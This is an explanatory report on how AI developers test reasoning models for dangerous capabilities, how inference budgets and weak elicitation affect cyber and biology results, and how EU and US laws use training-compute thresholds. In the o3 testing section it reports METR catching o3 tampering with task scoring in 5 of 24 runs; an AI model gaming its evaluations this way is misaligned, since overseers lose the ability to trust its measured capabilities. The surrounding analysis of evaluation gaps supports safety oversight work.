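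Someone posting as Roon, who wrote about OpenAI as "we", replied on social media that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well. Roon said the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way", and that the tests were meant to certify that models were not dangerous, not to show off their abilities. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, found this explanation alarming because the main safety tests in o1's system card concerned a weaker model, and Roon's reassurance was that the released model was more capable. He asked OpenAI for comment on 11 December and had received no substantive answer by the afternoon of the 13th.

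On 19 December OpenAI added a section to the card listing the two versions. It had run the dangerous-capability tests and the external red teaming on the near-final checkpoint. It had tested the model released on 5 December for refusals, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round refusals) and similar matters. The changes made after the checkpoint were "incremental post-training improvements", mainly in following instructions and formats, and OpenAI had decided that the earlier results still applied.

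Mowshowitz had assumed that almost none of the card described the released model. He was wrong about the refusal and jailbreak tests but right about the tests that mattered most for the framework. He had also presumed that METR tested the final o1, but METR also had an earlier checkpoint.

OpenAI's reason for carrying the results over to the released o1 is also weaker than it looks. The company attributed most of the gap in the hacking tests to o1-preview following instructions better than the tested o1, but it also listed instruction-following among the improvements it made before releasing o1. The released o1 would therefore probably have done better at hacking tasks than the tested version, but OpenAI did not publish a new measurement.

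OpenAI released an improved o1 on 17 December, twelve days after the first, and stated that the card did not cover it. The list of tested versions also omits o1 pro, a variant that uses more compute on each answer.

Testing an old checkpoint with weak elicitation probably didn't change any decision. The beta framework allowed OpenAI to release a model rated Medium or below, so it could have released o1 even if better testing had raised the model's cybersecurity rating from Low to Medium. Mowshowitz would have been surprised by a High rating. He was more worried that the same testing problems could one day make a High model look like a Medium one.

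### What the tests found

| Area | o1-preview and o1 | o3-mini | Deep research | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low | Medium | below High |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium | Medium | Medium | below High (biological and chemical only) |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium | Medium | no longer rated |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | Medium | below High (AI self-improvement only) |

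A Medium rating for weapons meant that a model could help experts create a known threat. A High rating meant that it could help anyone with basic training in a relevant field do so. The o1 models received their persuasion rating because they could write arguments as convincing as those written by people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons*. To be cautious, OpenAI gave o1 and o3-mini the same ratings before and after applying its safeguards.

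Two ratings went up within a short time. OpenAI rated autonomy Low in December and Medium in January, and cybersecurity Low in January and Medium in February. From the o1 card to the deep research card is 82 days. If a company had tested on 5 December and then waited three months, its next test would have fallen in early March, after both changes. (Three months was Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's interval, not OpenAI's.)

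Some of that rise may come from better measurement, since the December ratings were based on the weaker checkpoint of o1. But the o3 results are hard to explain by measurement alone. OpenAI found that o3, given 12 attempts per task, completed 89% of the high-school hacking tasks, 68% of the college ones and 59% of the professional ones. The professional score had been 13% about four months earlier. OpenAI may have changed the test set-up a little in the meantime, but hardly enough to explain that increase. It attributed the improvement to better use of tools and the ability to make use of long attempts.

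These were still contest problems. In two simulated computer networks, o3 could not complete an attack on its own or with hints. It succeeded only when the testers gave it part of the solution as code. Pattern Labs, an outside security firm, concluded that o3 would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help.

The models came closer to the threshold in biology. A version of o3 without safety training could put together information on all five stages of creating a biological threat, and OpenAI noted that the test had little room left to measure further improvement. On questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, the same version, when allowed to search the web, did better than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience, but not as well as their consensus answers. OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create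 known biological threats, and expected them to gain that ability soon.

The biology tests warned OpenAI that its models were approaching the High threshold, and it began to strengthen its safeguards before it believed a model had crossed it. This was possible because OpenAI launched a new reasoning model every month or two, so a rule requiring tests before launch led to fairly frequent testing. The same rule would not have provided this protection at a company that kept its models internal for a year.

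The ratings also became less informative in April 2025, when OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels. "Below High" covers everything from harmless to nearly dangerous, so the published ratings no longer show whether a model has moved closer to the threshold. OpenAI explained that the lower levels had not been "operationally involved" in its work. This is hard to reconcile with the o1 card, where OpenAI wrote that it had increased its monitoring for weapons and persuasion risks because of their Medium rating.

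### How much the testers drew out

METR's work on o1 shows how much a result can depend on elicitation. With a simple set of tools, o1 seemed to do worse on METR's tasks than a model already available to the public. After METR adapted the set-up, partly by letting o1 choose among six options at each step, o1 performed about as well as people who had two hours per task.

METR did not regard this as an upper limit, because it estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, such as those caused by incorrect tool use. If a hypothetical agent failed 60 out of 100 tasks, 42 of those failures would be spurious, and fixing them all could raise its score from 40 to as much as 82. METR also lacked information about the tool formats OpenAI had used in training, and having it might have fixed some of the failures at once.

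A new kind of model makes this problem worse. Much of what testers had learned over years of prompting ordinary assistants did not apply to models that plan at length and had learned to use tools differently. Mowshowitz thought this section of the card deserved the most attention, because testers might go on underestimating each new type of agent. OpenAI agreed in general terms, calling its results a lower bound on what its models could do, but it did not offer the upper bound that a developer needs to show that a model is safe.

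METR had 15 days to test early versions of o3. According to OpenAI's summary, METR found that o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 50% reliability, which was more than it had projected from earlier trends. This counts against the gradual improvement that the 2023 schedules had assumed. METR also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of attempts. In one task, which asked for a faster program, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. METR did not think o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but it warned that tests on a finished model can give only limited assurance and suggested testing during development as well.

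### Anthropic's admitted lapses

Anthropic is the only one of the three companies known to have published a list of its own failures to follow its first policy. It did so on 15 October 2024, the day its second policy took effect. It named four:

- It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
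- It had replaced the placeholder tasks for autonomy without updating the policy, which on one reading it should have done.
- In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer.

Missing the deadline by three days was the clearest breach but the least important. Anthropic estimates that post-training improvements amount to 3x a year, which is less than 1% in three days. The company used the extra time to improve its elicitation, which was probably worth the delay. In response to the breach, it extended the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed tests.

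The weak elicitation could have mattered far more. Davidson and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting produced a gain of more than 9x on many benchmarks, which is larger than the sixfold buffer. That figure does not carry over directly to dangerous abilities, but any user can apply the technique for free, and OpenAI had just trained o1 to use it.

Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low, and argued that its models were still far enough from the thresholds for the lapses to have posed minimal risk. This is plausible for the models of that time, since a model that fails nearly every task in a test will not usually become dangerous because someone has improved the prompt. But the argument depends on knowing the distance to the threshold. Anthropic admitted that in one domain its techniques could not confidently predict that distance in the terms its policy required,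 so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

Anthropic regarded this too as a minimal risk "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", though it added that it might need quantitative predictions in future. OpenAI's published results for o1 were already evidence against the assumption of smooth improvement in mathematics and programming.

Outsiders could hardly have discovered most of these lapses, because only Anthropic had the test dates and internal reports. It deserves some credit for disclosing the lapses. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not published similar lists, but that isn't evidence that they followed their policies any better.

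### Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1

Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025 under the second policy. Raw compute would not have triggered a full assessment, because Epoch AI's compute estimates for this model and its predecessor are almost the same. The gain in performance probably would have triggered one, at least on mathematics with extended thinking switched on. It is unclear whether the new six-month limit would have. If Anthropic had finished the late round of tests in early October 2024, the limit would have run until April, well after the release.

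Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, may be the exception among these models. Epoch AI estimates that it took 4.4 times as much training compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so even raw compute would have exceeded the fourfold threshold. But the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is uncertain enough that the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.5x to 14x, and only Anthropic can say whether the rule would have fired.

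Google DeepMind released its first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, in December 2024. The company's target for putting its framework into practice was early 2025, so strictly speaking no clause was yet in operation. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed in March 2025. Google has not published either model's training compute or said exactly how it would measure effective compute, so an outsider cannot apply the sixfold rule to them. The three-month clause is easier to apply. If Google DeepMind had last tested its models around the launch of Flash Thinking, a new test would have been due at about the time it released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

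DeepSeek does not appear to have had a published policy of this kind when it released R1 in January 2025, and METR's survey of twelve company policies later that year did not include one from it. R1 is nevertheless the best case for trying out the rules, because DeepSeek disclosed so much about how it made the model. Suppose that DeepSeek had adopted all three companies' triggers and had tested V3 on its release in December 2024:

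| Trigger | Change from V3 to R1 | Test due? |
|---|---|---|
| 2x, 4x or 6x raw compute | about 1.01x to 1.03x | no |
| 2x, 4x or 6x effective compute | too few comparable models for an estimate | unknown |
| Three months since the last test | about one month | no |
| "Major algorithmic breakthrough" | reinforcement learning on checkable problems | yes, if DeepSeek judged it so |
| Planned release | release in January 2025 | yes |

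Even Epoch AI's much higher estimate of R1's reinforcement learning compute would raise the first figure to only 1.2x. The time-based trigger would not have fired either, because the reinforcement learning runs for R1-Zero and R1 took less than 12 days combined.

Only the planned release would have required a test without anyone first having to measure the improvement or judge its importance. That test would also have been the last chance to act on a bad result, because DeepSeek published R1's weights and a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

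## Compute spent after the tests are over

After DeepSeek published R1's weights, anyone with suitable hardware could decide how much compute to use when running it. Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic have less freedom, but they can also ask for longer reasoning, resubmit a task or leave an agent running overnight. None of this changes a model's weights or its training compute.

The amounts are also tiny compared with training. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token. An agent that processed 50 million tokens with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would therefore use about 4 × 10^18 FLOP. That is roughly a millionth of V3's pretraining compute, too little to make a visible difference if added to the training total. A performance-based measure could detect the improvement, but only if the developer retested the model with a larger budget, which no compute trigger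 requires.

### What a larger budget buys

An agent can use extra tokens in many separate short runs or in one long run, where it explores, notices mistakes and tries something else. A long run soon exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once, so testers have the model replace older parts of the record of the run with a summary.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, using unusually large compute budgets. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In half of the runs it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that its answer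 had been saved. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the upper end of what published tests normally allow to the largest the team tried.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
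| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

(HealthBench has its own point scale, and the averages hide large differences between models.)

The two software benchmarks gained little partly because testers already run them with large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of its work on this question, reports a rise of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget grew from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely moved even though the budget grew more than 600-fold, and all six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

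AISI's explanation is that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. The results on Humanity's Last Exam fit this. Repeated submissions raised the share of questions that models eventually solved by 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they were not.

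Even the 9 points overstate the models' performance, because McFadyen and colleagues gave a run full credit if any of its submissions was right, whether or not the model could identify it. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The lower score reflects what a user who cannot tell good medical advice from bad would get.

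HealthBench is weak evidence that extra inference adds little to the danger from biology, even if it makes hacking more dangerous. The benchmark tests advice to patients and doctors, not help with building a weapon, and McFadyen and colleagues point out that the flat curve may come from their set-up or from the model that did the grading.

### A hundred attempts at two per cent

Repeated attempts are the simplest way to turn money into capability. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

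1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 2% chance of completing a task on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 18% in ten attempts, 51% in 35 and 87% in 100. The model would usually fail such a task under Anthropic's early one-in-ten rule for autonomy tasks, but a user who paid for 100 attempts would usually get it done.

That 87% is useful only to someone who can recognise the success. Someone who picks one of the 100 results at random still has a 2% chance of holding the right one, and a majority vote would probably choose a wrong answer. Even a check that accepts every correct result and only 2% of the wrong ones will leave, on average, two correct results and two false ones from 100 attempts, and the user will have to act on them to tell them apart. A hacker can see at once whether a break-in worked, but a person in a laboratory may have to carry out each procedure for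 weeks to find out.

The formula also assumes that every attempt is a fresh draw with the same odds, which is rarely true. The attempts come from the same model, which has the same gaps in its knowledge every time. Some tasks are within its reach and others aren't, and an average of 2% can conceal very different situations:

| How a 2% average can arise | Tasks solved at least once in 100 attempts |
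|---|---|
| 2% chance on every task | 87% |
| 4% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest | 49% |
| 20% chance on a tenth of the tasks, none on the rest | 10% |
| certain success on 2 tasks in 100, none on the rest | 2% |

Testers cannot distinguish between these with one attempt per task. They have to run each task many times and look at each task's results separately.

McFadyen and colleagues' figures for FrontierMath show how far real attempts can be from independent. With 10 million tokens in a single run, models solved 62.5% of the problems on average. They gained 11.7 percentage points of that after the first million tokens, so a run of 1 million tokens would solve roughly 51%. If the problems were equally difficult, ten independent runs of that length would solve over 99% of them, but the actual figure was 65.3%. That gap is too wide to be explained by the test's small sample of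 twelve problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget into ten runs helped much more, raising the share solved from 42% to 61%.

Attempts within a single run depend on each other even more, because the model can see what it has already tried. This can help it avoid repeating a mistake, but it often gets stuck. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsolved runs ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer, not because it had run out of tokens.

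Outside a test, a failed intrusion may alert the target, and a hundred similar requests may alert the company that provides the model. Later attempts are then less likely to succeed than the first.

### Hacking tests at different budgets

The best measurements of inference scaling in a dangerous ability come from cybersecurity. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests that AISI and Irregular, a security company, each ran on part of their private task collections. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (steps in which the model acts and sees the result). Models from before November 2025 improved with larger budgets, but newer models improved more and could productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers usually allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million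 to 50 million tokens.

Success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is an illustration, not a measurement, but it can be taken a little further. It implies about 5.4 points per doubling:

| Budget, tokens | Success rate |
|---|---|
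| 2 million | 5% |
| 10 million | 17.5% |
| 50 million | 30% |
| 500 million | 48%, if the line continues |

If a developer had set its threshold at a 20% success rate, this model would pass as safe when tested with 10 million tokens but exceed the threshold with 50 million. A user who spent 500 million tokens, ten times as many as the larger test, would succeed nearly half the time. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds about 18 percentage points, which is a poor return on the money but can be enough to move a model across a threshold.

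A more realistic test, The Last Ones, gave a similar result. It is AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI later found that no model had completed the simulation with fewer than 30 million, so a tester with a limit of 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks.

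Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that a newer version of the same model levelled off before the limit. A 100-million-token test was therefore probably enough to show nearly all the newer version could do but too small for Mythos Preview, and nobody could have known that before running it.

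These simulations are easier than real attacks because they have no active defenders and do not penalize the model for setting off alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to their network, but that the test cannot show whether it could attack well-defended ones. Giving the model more tokens will not show this either, so the institute needs a simulation with active defenders.

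The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI measures a model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend across models from the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. The 14-hour figure calls for some caution because it comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the longest task in the collection, which takes 12 hours according to AISI in May 2026.

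AISI found that the number of tokens needed for a task grows roughly in line with the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. However, the relationship is loose, and AISI has checked it only for hacking and software tasks.

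### Who can pay

At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's attempts cost from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. A hundred attempts at AISI's average price would cost $1,000, the amount Anthropic allowed for a single attempt at an autonomy task in its 2023 tests.

Irregular proposes measuring the *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 an attempt and a 2% success rate, it is $500. This cost is very high when the token limit is too low for the model to finish, falls as the limit rises, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. Irregular and AISI suggest looking for its lowest point. That is a good guide to what a criminal business would spend, but a less reliable guide for an attacker who needs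 to succeed only once and cares little about the price.

Ord makes a similar distinction. If each task takes a hundred times as much inference, a given stock of chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. This slows the spread of a new capability through the economy and makes stolen weights less valuable to a thief who wants to run the model at scale. But someone who wants help with a weapon may need good answers to only a few questions. For that person, inference scaling increases the number of models that are good enough. Heavy use of compute at inference therefore protects more against mass misuse than against rare, serious misuse.

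That protection also weakens over time. AISI points out that more people can afford larger budgets as the cost per token falls. If the price of a given level of ability fell by a factor of 5 to 10 in a year, the $1,000 set of attempts would cost $100 to $200 a year later, and the safeguards would be the same unless someone had reviewed them.

Not everyone agrees that growing budgets explain much of the recent progress. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, separates two reasons why AI agents cost more to run than they used to. Agents may be taking on longer tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or they may be using more compute relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. Only the second is inference scaling in the strict sense. In another analysis, of METR's data, Redwood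 found that the second effect was small. Even when it limited spending on each task to 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months.

This is compatible with AISI's steeper trend at high budgets because the two limits work differently. Redwood's limit grows with the length of the task, whereas AISI's is the same for every task. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, a 14-hour task costs $1,400 in human labour, and 1/32 of that is about $44, which is more than AISI's average attempt cost even at its high limit. A test may therefore miss little if its token limit grows with the length of the task, but a lot if the limit is low and fixed.

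METR has avoided the question by running each model until its score stops rising. Ord explains that it does this because its headline time horizons are meant to show the best that a model can do at any cost. AISI notes that METR's results suggest that scores may not keep rising at high budgets on all software tasks. But METR (2026) has acknowledged that reporting the score at the plateau makes no sense if there is no plateau. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, METR researcher joelbkr admits that METR does not know where the limits lie, and suggests that the best candidates for very large budgets are big software projects that an agent can divide into parts and machine-learning experiments that reward many tries.

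METR also describes the reverse measure, fixing a score and reporting the least spending that reaches it. For a dangerous ability this would be the more useful number, because a safety team learns more from "this model can complete the attack for $300" than from "this model completes the attack 30% of the time". If a model never reaches the score, testers can report only that reaching it costs more than they spent.

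The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a related proposal, the "expenditure horizon", as the budget at which an AI agent and a person must spend the same amount to achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget and the person is cheaper above it. An ordinary employer would therefore stop using the agent at that point, but an attacker might continue, since few experts will help with an attack for an ordinary wage.

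### What OpenAI and Anthropic said about later gains

Both companies knew that users might get more out of a model than the testers had. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI described any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. To make that estimate more accurate, it tests models at their highest-capability settings, with almost no refusals and the best software tools available. It also promises to watch for better elicitation techniques and to reassess its evaluations "as needed".

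The statement is correct, but a lower bound can't show that a model is safely below a threshold. OpenAI says it allows for the uncertainty but doesn't say by how much, and it sets no date or event for the reassessment. The framework does require new tests when deployment conditions change significantly, such as when OpenAI allows fine-tuning or releases the weights. A new product setting with ten times the thinking time could count as such a change, but a customer running the existing product a thousand times would not trigger new tests.

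Anthropic's May 2025 policy was more specific. After a full assessment, the company had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". A footnote defines widely accessible techniques as those available to a moderately resourced group without a lot of custom infrastructure or confidential information. Anthropic therefore took responsibility for foreseeable improvements that such a group could make, but not for surprising ones. It also accounted for the possibility that someone would fine-tune or steal the model in the months after testing, though it called estimating these effects "very difficult" and relied on informal forecasts.

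The exclusion is reasonable to a point, since no company can promise to foresee everything. But reasoning training in 2024 was arguably a surprise of this kind, and it became widely accessible within months, when DeepSeek published its method. Anthropic's main protection against the next such surprise was its rule of reassessing models after six months' worth of new elicitation techniques.

A larger inference budget is neither an advance nor surprising, so the exclusion should not cover it. It falls under Anthropic's rule on elicitation, which requires testers to have enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers. The rule lists scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting as resources, but Anthropic did not say how many tokens, attempts or dollars a realistic attacker has. AISI's results suggest that whether a model passes can depend on these amounts.

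### Reporting a curve instead of a score

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report capability over a range of budgets, state how many submissions they allowed and what feedback the model received, and compare old and new models at equal budgets. A reader can then see whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. AISI says it now tests models this way and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the points at which a larger budget no longer lets a model solve harder tasks.

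In *The Inference Gap* (2026), Caparelli Piochi goes further, proposing that developers declare the largest reasoning budget users can select for a call to the model and run their dangerous-capability tests at that budget. Developers could then no longer test a model at low settings and sell it with higher ones. But a limit on each call does not limit the total compute spent on a task, and Caparelli Piochi notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls for one task. A developer also cannot enforce any limit on weights it has published. For those models, he proposes only that the developer disclose the information alongside the model.

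Someone must also decide which point on the curve matters, and one way would be to start from the attacker's budget. Suppose a developer wants to be sure that nobody with $1,000 can carry out a certain attack with its model during the year after release. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 in that year, the developer should test with $5,000 to $10,000 per task now. This safety buffer would be measured in money instead of training compute, and an outsider could check it from a published test report without knowing how the developer trained the model.

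Such tests are affordable for short hacking tasks. AISI has a collection of 71, and at the average price, five attempts at each would cost about $3,600 and a hundred attempts at each about $71,000. Tasks that take a person weeks would cost much more to test, since a single attempt may need a billion tokens or more. AISI hopes to forecast results at high budgets from cheaper runs. The forecasts will be least reliable for models that solve nothing until late in a long run, which was true of every model that completed The Last Ones.

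## Laws that use a fixed training-compute figure

A legal compute threshold serves a different purpose from the multiples in the companies' policies. Anthropic's fourfold rule set when the company had to test again, counting from the last model tested. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is an absolute figure that determines which developers have special duties. Further growth in compute doesn't change the status of a model already above that threshold.

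Reasoning training therefore made little legal difference for the largest models under the European law. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold. The doubtful cases are models just below a threshold, which can improve a great deal through reinforcement learning or longer answers without crossing it.

### What the European Union counts

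The EU's AI Act applies special rules to general-purpose AI models. *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how the European Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets those rules. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

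European law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk". Its provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market, must evaluate it, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider must keep assessing the risks throughout the model's life. The law therefore requires repeated testing, but uses training compute only to determine which providers must do it.

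The Commission says that, as a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of private training data. If a developer has a model write 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. By the same logic, the compute for all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's attempts would count, presumably including attempts that taught the model nothing.

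This wording covers reasoning training well, but its effect is limited because reinforcement learning added only about 1–3% to the compute behind DeepSeek-R1.

One of the more important exclusions is the compute used to train a "parent" model whose answers the developer's own model learns to imitate. Suppose a company trained a parent model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and has it write 500 billion tokens of worked solutions for a smaller model. If the parent has 200 billion active parameters, writing the solutions takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The company must count that compute towards the smaller model's total, but not the compute used to train the parent, which is a thousand times as much. If the solutions are publicly accessible, the company need not count the compute for writing them either, because the Commission accepts that developers may be unable to tell such text from other public data.

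A developer that builds on existing weights must count the compute that produced them towards the new model's total. DeepSeek, for example, would have had to count V3's pretraining towards R1. A company that only trained its model on R1's published answers would not have to count that compute.

The Commission also treats everything a developer does after starting a large pretraining run as work on the same model. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on GPT-4o, they could all count as one model. The compute used in each round of reinforcement learning is therefore added to the model's total. A developer whose model is below the threshold must track that total for as long as the model exists and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it.

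(The broad definition has an odd side effect. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a company could argue that a new product built on old pretraining gets the extra time too.)

### When another company does the reinforcement learning

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result only if the change is significant. The European Commission also uses a rough test for this, which is whether the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original model. If the original was above 10^25 FLOP and the modification passes this test, the modifier takes on the full systemic-risk duties.

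The Commission chose this figure because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, in ways the original developer could not foresee. R1 is strong evidence that a much smaller modification can change a model significantly, since its extra training doubled V3's score in competition mathematics. If another company had done the same work on V3, the compute it used would have been far below the one-third threshold, and the company would not have counted as the new model's provider under this test. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, calls it mainly forward-looking and says it may change its approach.

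The one-third rule can also leave a model above 10^25 FLOP without anyone clearly responsible for its systemic risks. For example, one company could train a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a second could add 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The second company added only 22% of the original compute, so the one-third rule does not make it a provider, and the first company never trained a model above the threshold. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying criterion is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

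### The American thresholds

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the first American threshold, requiring companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California then adopted the same figure in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

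The law names reinforcement learning explicitly. As Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, the 10^26 operations include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not have the Commission's detailed list of what to include and leave out:

| Compute used for | European Union | California |
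|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | counts | counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | counts | counts |
| Generating private training data, including discarded samples | counts | not named |
| Generating publicly accessible data | does not count | not named |
| Training a teacher model | does not count | not named |
| Training a separate reward model | does not count | not named |
| Safety tests | does not count | not named |
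| Answering users' requests | does not count | not named |

The compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning is most naturally treated as part of the reinforcement learning, so it should count in California too. It is less clear whether a developer should count the compute used to generate solutions separately for ordinary fine-tuning.

Counting reinforcement learning compute toward a legal threshold matters more as that stage grows. A model pretrained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP is below California's threshold of 10^26, but an equal amount of reinforcement learning would bring its total to 1.2 × 10^26. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4's post-training alone.

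SB 53 also has a revenue test and applies primarily to companies with at least $500 million in yearly gross revenue, according to the encyclopedia article *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its main duties apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and compute tests. A company with enough revenue is not covered if its largest model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a smaller company whose model exceeds the compute threshold is exempt from most of the duties.

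New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compared the RAISE Act, when it was still a bill, with California's law on how each defined the harm it was meant to prevent. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that the developer could foresee and that is more than trivial, such as the risk that a model will play a part in killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, or do at least $1 billion in damage. The New York bill was narrower in one respect, because it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

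The EU duties have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Beyond Training*, from September 2026, still gives the European figure as 10^25 FLOP.

### A model below every line

A developer that pretrains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, almost twice as much as DeepSeek-V3, and adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP in total. This is 80% of the European threshold and 8% of the Californian one, so the developer has none of the special duties under either law unless the Commission intervenes.

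An older model might have taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP and had no reasoning training. Which of the two is stronger depends on how much the reinforcement learning is worth:

| Compute-equivalent gain of the newer model | Equivalent pretraining | Compared with the older model's 3 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 9 × 10^24 | weaker |
| 5x | 3 × 10^25 | equal |
| 10x | 6 × 10^25 | stronger |

Epoch AI's central estimate for mathematics and science tests was about 10x, so the newer model would probably win there. On tasks where reasoning training helps little, it would lose. Yet in the EU the older model would be subject to the systemic-risk duties in both cases and the newer one in neither. (The comparison assumes that pretraining methods have not improved. If they have, the newer model does better still.)

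The developer's estimate may also be wrong. The European Commission allows an error margin of 30% of the reported figure, so a developer could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true total was 1.04 × 10^25. A second round of reinforcement learning as large as the first would bring the reported total to exactly 10^25, which would still not meet the law's requirement of more than 10^25.

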